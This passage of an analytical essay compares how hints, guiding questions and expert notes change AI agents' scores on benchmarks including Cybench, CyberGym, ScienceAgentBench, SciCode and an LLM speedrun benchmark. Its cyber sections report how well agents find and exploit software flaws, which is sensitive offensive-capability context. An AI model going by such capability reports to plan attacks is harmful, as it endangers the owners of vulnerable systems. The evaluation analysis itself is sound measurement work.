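An unguided agent had 15 steps per task, where a step is one response containing a command or an answer. A guided agent had 5 steps per question. The percentages in an appendix to the paper fit a total of 171 questions, or about 4.3 per task, so the guided agent had about 21 steps per task on average, roughly 40% more than the unguided agent. The difference varies by task, since a guided agent had 10 steps on a task with two questions and 35 on one with seven.

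The gap therefore combines the effect of the questions with that of the extra effort. For a task with $q$ questions, let $s_G(b)$ be the success rate with the questions and $b$ steps in total, and $s_U(b)$ the rate without them. Then

$$s_G(5q) - s_U(15) = \left[s_G(5q) - s_U(5q)\right] + \left[s_U(5q) - s_U(15)\right].$$

The first bracket is the gain from the questions when both agents have the same number of steps. The second is the gain the unguided agent would get from a different number of steps, still without questions. Cybench's scores give only the sum. To separate the two, an evaluator would need one more set of runs that gives the agent $5q$ steps and no questions.

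Nine of the tasks have three questions, so both modes allow 15 steps. On those nine, the eight models had 23 successes without guidance and 22 with it. On the remaining tasks, where the guided agent had more steps, they had 8 successes without guidance and 13 with it. The net benefit of guidance came entirely from this second group, as one would expect if the extra steps explained much of it. But tasks with more questions also provide more guidance, and only four tasks in this group were ever solved, so this is weak evidence at most.

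The guided budget is also divided among the questions. An agent that answers the first question in two of its five steps cannot use the other three to find the flag, which may take most of the work, whereas an unguided agent can use its steps on any part of the task. This could explain the result on Dynastic, where both modes allowed 15 steps in total but the guided agent had only five for the last question.

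Short memory might also have handicapped the agent. The standard agent saw only the original prompt and its last three steps, so by the final question it might no longer have seen most of its work on the first. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the full history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 15.0% unguided and 10.0% guided, and GPT-4o scored 12.5% unguided and 17.5% guided. Forgetting therefore does not seem to explain why Claude did worse with the questions, although these were again single attempts.

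In the same period, the US and UK AI safety institutes ran a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench without subtask questions, using 100 steps and a different scaffold. According to Zhang and colleagues, it averaged 26.5% and solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes. They caution that the results are not directly comparable. Still, the score is 9 points above the best unguided result in the first table, a larger difference than the gap between any model's guided and unguided scores there.

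### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

The models' final scores differ little because most are close to zero. Without guidance, OpenAI o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus each solved four tasks. In the guided runs, o1-preview answered 80 of the 171 questions correctly and Claude 3 Opus answered 63. The eight models' subtask scores range from 8.2% to 46.8%.

The greater spread comes from tasks that the models could start but not finish. On Permuted, a cryptography challenge that no model solved, six of the eight models answered between two and four of the six questions. Models got at least one question right in 58.8% of all model-task pairs but found the flag in only 11% of the guided runs.

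However, partial credit counts a question as correct only if the model submits the right answer within five steps, a weakness that GPT-4o's score illustrates.

| Model | Questions answered (%) | Correct when answered (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2 | 69.4 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 58.3 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.9 | 56.8 | 36.8 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 78.4 | 59.7 | 46.8 |

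The last column is the product of the other two. When GPT-4o submitted an answer, it was right about as often as o1-preview and slightly more often than Claude 3 Opus, but its overall score was much lower because it left half the questions unanswered. It would have scored about 46% if it had submitted answers as often as o1-preview and kept its own accuracy, though the questions it skipped may well have been harder for it.

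GPT-4o even lost credit on tasks that it completed. On Primary Knowledge, a challenge with five questions, it found the flag but got none of the first four questions right. It scored 1 out of 5 there, while the same run counted as a full success in the guided score. The subtask score therefore depends on a model's willingness to report intermediate findings as well as on its skill. It also gives the same credit for naming a file as for carrying out an attack, and the published percentages are shares of all 171 questions, so a task with seven questions counts for more than a task with two. (The paper calls them averages over tasks, which would be slightly different.)

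A model can be good at locating a flaw but poor at exploiting it. This may be why o1-preview had the highest subtask score but found only four flags with guidance, three fewer than GPT-4o.

Robust CBC, the challenge that took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, shows the limit of this kind of help. The questions direct the agent toward the right family of cryptographic attack, but no model found the flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the four questions, and the other seven models answered none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the insights that take experts a long time to reach. The agent still had to see how to adapt the attack to this system. It also had to connect to the challenge's server, which questions about cryptography cannot help with. In one unguided run with the standard scaffold, Claude never managed to connect, whereas with the pseudoterminal it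 found the server and connected.

### From 17.5% to 100%

Cybench's website still defines all three scores for its leaderboard, but evaluators now mostly use the unguided one. LLM Stats' *CyBench* page, which collects published results, describes the benchmark as a measure of the unguided success rate and lists xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39.0%. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%. None of the 2025 and 2026 results described here includes a guided score.

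Anthropic's models reached the maximum score soon afterwards. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cyber tests in the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. These pass@1 (single-attempt) scores cover only 35 of the 40 tasks because Anthropic's test environment could not run the rest.

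Cybench was thus saturated by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. AI World, an online publication, reports that Anthropic's documentation for that model already called the benchmark saturated. It describes the Opus 4.6 result as the share of tasks solved within 30 tries, whereas the later summary gives a single-attempt rate measured over 30 trials per task. Solving tasks within 30 tries would be a much weaker achievement. Either way, Mythos Preview solved every task it was tested on in one attempt, so the guidance gap on those tasks can no longer be positive.

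A perfect score also hides differences between the strongest models. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research organization Epoch AI, near-saturated benchmarks caused part of the confusion over whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI judges the released version of Mythos Preview to be much better at developing exploits.

Evaluators have responded more often by making tests harder than by giving agents less help. The policy research institute RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that testing must go beyond capture-the-flag challenges to environments with active defenders. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos Preview, which suggests that even cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, may soon be too easy if nobody defends them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing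 existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular released a new benchmark of offensive tasks in late June and that others are in development.

### CyberGym's four levels of information

Some newer security benchmarks keep graded assistance, but they give the agent information at the start instead of asking it questions along the way. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, since fixed, in 188 software projects. The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs that input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix, and the agent succeeds if only the older version crashes.

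Each level includes everything from the level below it:

| Level | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code from before the fix |
| 1 | Also a short written description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also the crash report from a working input, with the functions and line numbers involved |
| 3 | Also the fix itself and the repaired source code |

This puts the levels in a definite order by how much they disclose, which a set of guiding questions cannot guarantee. The information also adds no extra steps. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), which tests smaller models on ten of the tasks, stresses that the levels differ only in the information supplied.

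Using GPT-4.1, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 3.5% at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. They also say that the crash report and the fix both raised the rate well above level 1. The 5.9-point gap between the first two levels is about the same size as the gaps in Cybench, but it corresponds to almost 90 tasks instead of two or three, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Another problem with the comparison is that at level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but the grader accepts only the one that the fix repaired, so an agent that finds a different real flaw fails. Across all their benchmark runs, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired programs, and these led them to nine unique flaws that nobody had reported before. The description at level 1 therefore helps the agent and also specifies which flaw it has to find. Part of the 5.9 points comes from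 specifying the flaw. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a version for the UK institute's testing software, separately counts inputs that also crash the repaired program.

Wang and colleagues call level 1 the primary task, and their website ranks agents by it. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* also uses level 1, on the grounds that it is the most realistic level and that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. The leaks are a fair reason to avoid the higher levels in a test of independent work, but they do not make those levels unrealistic. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers routinely study published fixes to attack systems that have not installed them, as an agent could do at level 3.

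Level 1 also gives the agent help. The description has a median length of only 24 words, but it often gives the approximate location and cause of the flaw, and Wang and colleagues removed tasks for which they could not write an informative one. In their worked example, the description names the faulty function and the condition that triggers the crash. The agent searched for that name, found a sample file of the right type and altered it until the program crashed. A level 1 score would therefore count as guided in Cybench, where the unguided agent gets no such hint.

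The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 with high reasoning, on a random subset of 300 tasks. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* now considers the level saturated, with scores clustered near the top, and argues that some of the remaining failures don't reflect a lack of ability. depthfirst is a security company with an interest in how such tests rank its products, but something similar happened with CORE-Bench, where faults in the tasks and grading kept agents from earning the last few points.

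When agents saturate a benchmark with levels, evaluators can easily make it harder by giving less help. CyberGym already has a level with less information, though evaluators would have to decide how to credit unexpected flaws. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which follows CyberGym's design, handles this better for attacks on websites. Its lowest level gives the agent only the site's address and asks it to find as many flaws as possible. The next level also identifies the vulnerable pages, and the highest adds the type of each flaw. In a thesis on the related benchmark BountyBench, Menders, one of the creators of Cybench, describes a similar scale, from discovering an unknown flaw to exploiting a specified one. Claude Code, one of the top-performing agents on BountyBench, succeeded on only 5% of the detection tasks with up to three attempts.

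## ScienceAgentBench: optional knowledge from domain experts

The hints in Cybench and CyberGym concern the system that the agent has to attack. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested more general help, a few sentences of background that a specialist would bring to a data analysis. The benchmark has two assistance levels, with and without these notes.

ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks come from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. In each task, the agent gets an instruction and a dataset and has to write a complete Python program. One task is to measure deforestation near roads in the Brazilian state of Rondônia, and another is to work out from motion-sensor data when a person fell asleep. Each task has its own success test, such as agreement with a reference answer.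 If the output is a figure, GPT-4o compares it with the reference figure, and the agent needs a score of at least 60.

Nine experts, all senior PhD students or professors, checked the tasks and wrote up to three pieces of knowledge for each task, with one to five sentences per piece. They could see the reference program but were asked not to leak it. For instance, they could suggest a range for a setting instead of its value, or quote a function's documentation instead of the line that calls it. In rare cases, they could reveal a detail that the agent needed.

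The instructions illustrated this with a task on the toxicity of chemical compounds to aquatic life. An expert might explain IGC50, the measurement that the model has to predict. They might also name the functions that draw the result, or explain how to estimate one atom's contribution to the toxicity by subtracting the prediction without that atom from the prediction with it. That subtraction is a single line in the reference program, so explaining it reveals more of the solution than explaining IGC50 does.

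### Predicting drug toxicity with and without the notes

The ClinTox task asks for a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic and whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The agent passes if its predictions on a test set have an ROC-AUC of at least 0.77. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold because the reference program reached it in all five runs.

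Without the notes, the agent sees molecules written as strings of text and has to decide how to turn them into numbers and which library to use. With the notes, it gets a description of the dataset and an instruction to use Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints, which record the small substructures in a molecule, from the chemistry library DeepChem. The reference program uses the same fingerprints from DeepChem before it trains a neural network.

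The grader checks only the predictions, so an agent without the notes could also pass with a simpler model from scikit-learn, a general-purpose library. An agent that follows the notes has to install DeepChem and call it correctly, and it may fail at either step. When Chen and colleagues examined 100 failed runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found that 19 had failed because of problems setting up the software. The notes can therefore make both a good model and a crash more likely.

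Both effects appear in a similar task, for which Chen and colleagues print the programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with and without help. The agent has to predict how strongly antiviral drugs bind to a COVID-19 target and rank them. Without the notes, Claude counted how often the letters C, N, O, F, P and S occur in each drug's text string and trained a random forest, a standard general-purpose model, on these counts. The program ran but ranked the drugs incorrectly.

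The expert's note for this task mentions the usual neural networks for representing drugs and their targets. Given this note, Claude installed DeepPurpose, the specialist library that the reference program uses, and set up the same types of network. But it loaded the data with a DeepPurpose function that could not read the benchmark's version of the dataset, and the program crashed.

Chen and colleagues had altered the datasets to catch models that recite code from their training data, and they count this crash as a sign of recitation. (Claude's network also had the same three layer sizes as the reference, a detail missing from the note.) They argue that a scientist would find the second program more useful than the first. That seems right for someone who can fix the loading step, though both programs have a success rate of zero.

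### The scores from 2024

Chen and colleagues used three scaffolds. With direct prompting, the model writes the program in one go and never runs it. Self-debug runs the program and returns any error messages so that the model can revise the program. OpenHands CodeAct gives the model a terminal, a Python interpreter and a web browser. The team ran five models with all three scaffolds and o1-preview with the first two. The table shows eight of these 17 pairings. A program is valid if it runs without errors and saves its output under the right file name.

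| Agent | Success without notes (%) | Success with notes (%) | Gap (points) | Valid without notes (%) | Valid with notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 17.7 | 21.6 | +3.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 11.8 | 10.8 | −1.0 | 52.9 | 41.2 |
| o1-preview, direct | 34.3 | 31.4 | −2.9 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 21.6 | 24.5 | +2.9 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 19.6 | 27.5 | +7.9 | 78.4 | 73.5 |
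| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug | 32.4 | 34.3 | +1.9 | 92.2 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o, self-debug | 22.6 | 23.5 | +0.9 | 83.3 | 71.6 |
| o1-preview, self-debug | 42.2 | 41.2 | −1.0 | 92.2 | 91.2 |

Each task is worth about one point, so Claude with self-debug solved two more tasks with the expert knowledge and o1-preview solved one fewer. GPT-4o in OpenHands gained eight tasks, the most of any pairing. Chen and colleagues observed that it was the only model to use the browser to look up more about that knowledge, which may explain the larger gain.

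With expert knowledge, success rose in 10 of the 17 pairings of model and scaffold and fell in 7, for an average gain of about 1.3 points. If the knowledge had no effect and each pairing were a coin toss, 10 or more rises would occur almost a third of the time. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that expert knowledge brings "consistent improvements" in success for most agents is therefore too strong. They leave o1-preview out of their analysis because it does extra reasoning, and without it the count is 10 rises and 5 falls. Four of those five falls were in the two Llama models, while Claude and Mistral Large 2 improved with every scaffold, so expert knowledge may well have helped some models and not others.

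The paper's claim also covers how closely the agent's program resembles the reference program, and here it holds. The resemblance score rose in all 17 pairings, including the seven in which success fell. The notes clearly changed what the agents wrote. But the experts who wrote the notes could see the reference program, so one would expect the agents' programs to resemble it more closely whether or not they worked better.

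### Best of three runs

Every score in the table comes from the best of three runs, so the success rates are in effect pass@3 scores. Selecting the best run affects the gap as well as the scores.

If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ in a single run, its pass@3 over independent runs is $1-(1-p)^3$. If the notes raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is 30 points for a single run but only about 12 for the best of three. If they raise it from 0 to 0.1, the gain is 10 points for a single run and 27 for the best of three. Scoring the best of three runs therefore reduces the measured gain when the notes make an agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve, and increases it when they give the agent a small chance of solving a new task.

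An appendix to the paper gives averages over the three runs, and several gaps differ considerably there. Claude with self-debug rose from 22.9% to 27.8%, a gap of 4.9 points instead of 1.9. The notes mainly made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. The gap for GPT-4o in OpenHands shrinks from 7.9 points to 3.6, and the gap for o1-preview with self-debug goes from −1.0 to +0.7. Average scores rose in 12 of the pairings and fell in 5, with an overall gain of about 1 point.

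Most of these gaps are small. The standard deviation between runs was typically one to three points, or one to three tasks, so a gap of a point or two in either direction means little for a single pairing. The clearest loss was for o1-preview with direct prompting, which fell from 23.9% to 18.3% with a standard deviation of only 0.5 at each level. Its average with self-debug hardly changed, which suggests the notes led it into errors it could correct once it saw the error messages.

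### More correct results from fewer working programs

The share of valid programs, however, fell with the notes in 14 of the 17 pairings in the best-of-three results, and by almost 5 points on average across all 17. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. Some notes led the agents to replace basic tools they knew well with specialised ones they used wrongly, for example by calling functions that do not exist. In other tasks, an agent without the notes did not know what to do and wrote a program that ran but achieved nothing, such as one that saved an empty figure. With the notes, it attempted a real analysis, which was more likely to crash.

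Success requires a valid program, so the success rate $s$ is the share of valid programs $v$ times the share $c$ of those programs that produce the right result:

$$s = v \times c.$$

Success therefore rises whenever $c$ grows by a larger factor than $v$ shrinks. For Claude with direct prompting, $v$ fell from 36.0% to 33.0% on average over the three runs, while $c$ rose from about 33% to 51%.

The change is easier to follow in numbers of programs. Three runs of 102 tasks make 306 programs at each level, and the averages convert to these counts:

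| Agent | Notes | Correct result | Ran, but wrong result | Not valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | No | 36 | 74 | 196 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Yes | 51 | 50 | 205 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug | No | 70 | 187 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug | Yes | 85 | 163 | 58 |
| o1-preview, direct | No | 73 | 99 | 134 |
| o1-preview, direct | Yes | 56 | 83 | 167 |

With both scaffolds, the notes left Claude with 24 fewer programs that ran but gave a wrong result. In exchange it had 15 more correct programs and 9 more that were not valid. This is a good trade, since a program that runs and gives a wrong result is no use to a scientist and may be worse than one that visibly fails. For o1-preview, 33 more programs failed to run, and there were 17 fewer correct ones. It was the strongest model in the test and probably had more working solutions to lose when a note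 suggested a different tool. (Hints about the solution itself can also lower an agent's score.)

Expert knowledge seems to have harmed Claude if we measure only whether its programs ran. Part of the drop may also come from the benchmark's altered datasets, which break the ready-made loading functions in specialist libraries. An agent that sticks to basic tools and reads the files directly avoids this problem.

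### The setting used in later results

OSU NLP Group, the team behind the benchmark, gives a run command on its *ScienceAgentBench* code page. The command includes expert knowledge only if the user switches it on, so the default is the unguided level.

The official leaderboard is now part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues run the benchmark with the self-debug scaffold and report 30% for GPT-5 and 27% for o4-mini. The best result on the *ScienceAgentBench Leaderboard* is 33.33%, by OpenAI's o3. The scores don't cover the newest models because the project has paused adding them, according to a notice on its *SciCode Leaderboard*.

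The leaderboard lists one accuracy figure per agent and has no column for the knowledge setting, so it doesn't show the guidance gap. The setting also affects how much progress the figures imply. Because the o3 result comes from a single run, the fair comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over single runs, not its best of three. o3 scores about 10 points higher than Sonnet's 2024 average without notes and 5.5 points higher than its average with notes.

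At least one recent method seems to have results both with and without expert knowledge. Wizwand's *Scientific Code Generation on ScienceAgentBench (test)*, a page that collects published scores, lists a 2026 method called LCP twice with GPT-4o, with success rates of 27.5% and 26.5%, beside the pairs of scores from the original paper. If the two entries correspond to the two knowledge settings, the gap between the settings is one task. The entry with the higher success rate has the lower share of valid programs (87.3% against 90.2%), the same pattern as in 2024.

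*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) uses the tasks to test a different sort of note. After an agent fails, a "curator" writes a structured note on what went wrong, and a new agent gets this note when it tries the same task. The study also tests a plain retry, in which the new agent gets no note, to separate the note's benefit from that of a second attempt. The study covers only the 38 tasks that code can grade deterministically, which removes the noise from GPT-4o's judgments of figures but makes each task worth 2.6 percentage points.

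### SciCode's scientific background

The gain from expert notes was much more uniform in *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of scientific programming. It divides 80 research problems into 338 subproblems, each asking for one Python function. Scientists wrote optional background for the subproblems, such as the relevant formulas and the reasoning behind them. A main problem counts as solved only if every subproblem in it is correct. In the standard setup, the model gets no background and has to build on its own earlier answers.

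| Model | Subproblems without background (%) | Subproblems with background (%) | Main problems without background (%) | Main problems with background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 35.4 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.6 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

All ten models that Tian and colleagues tested improved on both measures, with subproblem scores rising by 4.5 to 10.8 points. The main-problem scores are based on 65 test problems, so Claude went from solving three problems to solving eight.

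One likely reason for the difference from ScienceAgentBench is that the scientists wrote SciCode's reference solutions with widely used packages such as NumPy and SciPy, so the background can supply a formula without steering the model to an unfamiliar library. Each function also has a fixed name, inputs and outputs, which makes a better method less likely to fail on a technicality.

Tian and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the models lacked scientific knowledge and reasoning ability. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) later checked the 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause the grader to reject a correct solution. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer, corrected the rest and tested five models with and without the background.

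| Model | Subproblems without background (%) | Subproblems with background (%) | Main problems without background (%) | Main problems with background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 95.1 | 65.6 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5 | 97.2 | 51.6 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 57.8 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1 | 90.2 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 68.8 |

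The gaps are larger than in 2024, but this does not show that newer models depend more on help, because the earlier models had to build on their own answers, whereas here each step can use the correct functions from earlier steps. The corrections also matter, because background cannot improve a score if the grader rejects the right answer.

With the background, the best models score close to the ceiling. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on subproblems by 5 points with the background and by more than 14 without it. In BIRD, by contrast, expert knowledge separated two models that were tied without it. The assistance level that better separates models depends on how close their scores are to the floor or the ceiling.

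Hu and colleagues also examined 31 subproblems that at least two of the three strongest models in this table failed without the background and passed with it. In some, the models lacked a fact. For example, they used k instead of 2k as the momentum for light scattering backwards off a layered material. In others, they could not reconstruct a long derivation, and three models arrived at three different equations for the same system.

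But in one problem, the task statement already specified an unusual form of the equations, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version. The background only repeated what the statement had said, though a model can need that repetition. In another problem, the models had the right method but made small errors, such as halving a time step twice. Hu and colleagues call all these causes knowledge gaps, which fits the first two cases better than the last two.

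The background also affects how to read SciCode's most widely quoted scores. Hu and colleagues cite the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, which in July 2026 listed Claude Fable 5 at 60%, Kimi K3 at 59% and GPT-5.5 at 56%. When they ran the original, uncorrected benchmark with the background, the same models scored 59.2%, 60.3% and 55.7%. The match strongly suggests that the leaderboard scores include the background, since withholding it lowered the scores of the models in the table by 10 to 22 points on the corrected version. If so, Claude Fable 5's 60% should be compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2024 score of 35.4% with background, not with the 26.0% that Tian and colleagues reported for the standard setup.

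## The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark: one improvement described in three ways

ScienceAgentBench and SciCode each have only one version of their notes, so an evaluator can only include or omit them. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes each solution in three ways and tests whether the form of the description matters.

The solutions come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model is a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Contestants train it on eight H100 graphics processors until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. This took 45 minutes in mid-2024. By May 2025, contestants had brought it below 3 minutes through 20 successive improvements, each with published code and a summary of the changes. Muon, an optimizer (the rule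 that adjusts a model's weights during training), first appeared in the speedrun, and developers have since used it to train much larger models.

Nineteen of these twenty improvements became tasks. The other one only upgraded PyTorch, the software library the scripts use. In each task, the agent gets the training script of one record and has to make it faster, ideally as fast as the next record. The grader measures how long the new script takes to reach a loss of 3.28.

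### Pseudocode, text and a short paper

The agent gets one of these levels of help:

- Level 0 is the script with no hint.
- Level 1 is pseudocode, an outline of the changes in the style of a program.
- Level 2 is a text that describes the changes and explains why they help.
- Level 3 is a "mini-paper" with an abstract, a method section and results.

Two more regimes combine hints, one using levels 1 and 2 and the other using all three levels, for a total of six. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, drafted the hints from the old and new code, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

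The first improvement cut the training time from 45 to 31.4 minutes with a better-tuned learning rate and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding the order of words. The pseudocode outlines the embeddings and gives the new batch size, but not the new learning rate. The text description includes the learning rate's increase from 0.0015 to 0.0018, but wrongly describes it as threefold. The mini-paper gives the full learning-rate schedule and includes fragments of Python. It also reports results for a model with 355 million parameters, which the task never trains. Both the pseudocode and the text description list periodic saving of the model among the improvements, although saving doesn't increase speed and the agent's instructions require it to stay off.

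Levels 1 and 2 have no clear order, because each contains details that the other lacks. Level 3 should disclose the most, because R1 wrote it from the other two hints and was told to include the pseudocode, but it also surrounds the useful details with the most other text. The three numbers therefore work best as names of formats. The assistance is strictly cumulative, as in CyberGym's levels, only in the sequence of no hint, level 1, levels 1 and 2 together, and all three together.

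The instructions also change with the hints. Without a hint, the prompt tells the agent to consider ideas, write pseudocode for each step and think about likely difficulties before coding. With a hint, the prompt omits this advice and asks only for the finished code. Comparing level 0 with the other regimes therefore mixes the effect of the hint with the effect of being told to plan.

### The fraction of speedup recovered

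The time for a script to reach the target loss is a continuous quantity, so the benchmark can give partial credit without subtasks. Let $t_{\text{old}}$ be the time of the record the agent starts from, $t_{\text{new}}$ the time of the next human record and $t_{\text{agent}}$ the time of the agent's script. The fraction of speedup recovered is

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}},$$

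and an agent's overall score is the mean over the 19 tasks. Zhao and colleagues reran the human scripts on their own machines, so that all three times come from the same hardware.

Record 12 lowered the published time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, a saving of 2.17 minutes. An agent that gets the old script down to 6.55 minutes saves 0.65 minutes, so it recovers 30% of the human improvement. An agent that leaves the script unchanged scores 0%, and one that slows training to 7.85 minutes scores −30%. A time of 4.5 minutes would beat the human record and score 124%. The formula gives no value for an agent whose scripts all crash or never reach the target loss.

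The mean gives every task the same weight, however much time the human saved. The first improvement saved 13.6 minutes, but the last saved about 3.5 seconds, cutting the record from 2.992 to 2.933 minutes. A script that runs one second slower than the old record loses 0.1 percentage points on the first task and 28 on the last. Training times vary a little from run to run, so scores on the last few tasks are much noisier.

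The grader also doesn't check how the agent achieved its time. An agent given a description of Muon can earn full credit with a different improvement, and an agent at level 0 doesn't have to guess what the humans did. This avoids the problem at CyberGym's lowest level, where the grader rejects a real but unexpected flaw. Zhao and colleagues separately compared the agents' code with the human code to see whether agents had followed the hints. Scripts closer to the human solution tended to recover more of the speedup, but the correlation was modest for most models and hints.

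### Results from 6,840 runs

Zhao and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five search methods. In the simplest, flat search, the agent writes many independent revisions of the starting script and keeps the fastest. The other four build on earlier revisions, and two of them also let the agent repair scripts that crashed. The most elaborate, multi-AIDE, repairs scripts and tries several revisions from each starting point.

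With 19 tasks, six regimes, five search methods, four models and three random seeds, this comes to 6,840 runs, each on eight H100s. A run could last up to 20 hours and took about 10 on average. (The paper gives the total as 6,840 × 8 GPU hours, which would be right only if each run took one hour.)

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The next table gives the recovery with hints, averaged over the five search methods.

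| Model | Pseudocode (%) | Text (%) | Mini-paper (%) | Pseudocode and text (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41 | 20 | 16 | 33 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 24 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

The guidance gap for o3-mini with pseudocode is therefore at least 21 points. But its score falls from level 1 to level 3, the opposite of what the numbering suggests. Adding the text to the pseudocode lowered its recovery by 5 to 13 points with all five search methods. When the mini-paper was added as well, recovery was still lower than with pseudocode alone for four of the five methods. The exception was multi-AIDE, where o3-mini recovered 46% with all three hints and 43% with pseudocode alone. The 46% is the best result in the study, though the 3-point difference is within the variation between seeds.

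R1 shows nearly the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues report that it generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. With all three hints it did better than with any single one under every search method, and with one method its recovery rose from 9% to 40%. Hints could therefore appear to harm R1 or to help it a great deal, depending on whether a benchmark provided only one or all three together.

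The researchers also write that the solutions R1 wrote with hints scored lower than unchanged code would. This can be true of only some runs, because unchanged code scores zero and all of R1's averages in the table are positive.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that combining hints affects the models differently because o3-mini handles long prompts less well, while R1's reasoning benefits from them. The results also fit a simpler explanation for o3-mini, that the extra text contains mistakes and irrelevant changes like those in the first task. Testing a longer hint without such material, or a short one padded with harmless text, would distinguish between the two explanations. For Gemini and Claude, combining hints mostly had a small effect or one whose direction depended on the search method.

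A minority of good runs also raised the averages for Gemini and Claude, which succeeded only rarely. When the researchers averaged only the middle half of the runs, both models scored close to zero, behind R1. Claude could write a much faster script, but its searches gradually filled up with scripts that crashed.

These differences make a help threshold hard to define. If the target is 40% recovery, o3-mini's average across search methods meets it with pseudocode but not with pseudocode plus text, so there is no level of help above which the model always passes.

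### Later records and accumulated errors

Recovery tended to fall as the speedrun progressed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the growing complexity of the changes, which is plausible because later scripts contain more interacting parts. But the difficulty didn't increase steadily. Record 18, for example, only lowered a cap on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15. The improvements also became smaller, so a slight slowdown lowers the score more in later tasks.

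Every task normally starts from the human record, so the agent gets all earlier improvements already implemented. In a further experiment, the researchers gave o3-mini all three hints and multi-AIDE, their best combination, but made it build each record on its own previous script. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second (compared with about 60% when it started from the human script), and none of the third.

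The hints describe a change from one human script to the next, so they fit less well once the agent's script differs from the human one. This makes it hard to say how much of the collapse comes from accumulated bugs and how much from hints that no longer apply. Either way, the ordinary scores measure single steps with the earlier steps done correctly, so they would greatly overstate how far o3-mini could get through the whole series alone.

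### Failing with the idea in hand

An agent without a hint has to find an improvement and then implement it. With a full description, it only has to implement it, so a failure cannot come from lacking the main idea. (InnovatorBench, another benchmark for AI research agents, makes a similar separation with ground-truth hints.) Even at its best single hint level, o3-mini missed 59% of the human speedup, so implementation was a serious obstacle in itself for the models of early 2025.

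Record 12, for example, replaced the script's attention code with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for programming how a language model relates words to one another. The change made training 30% faster, though METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes it as essentially a migration to the new tool. On average over all the regimes and search methods, o3-mini recovered only 10% of this speedup, or about 13 of the 130 seconds that the human saved.

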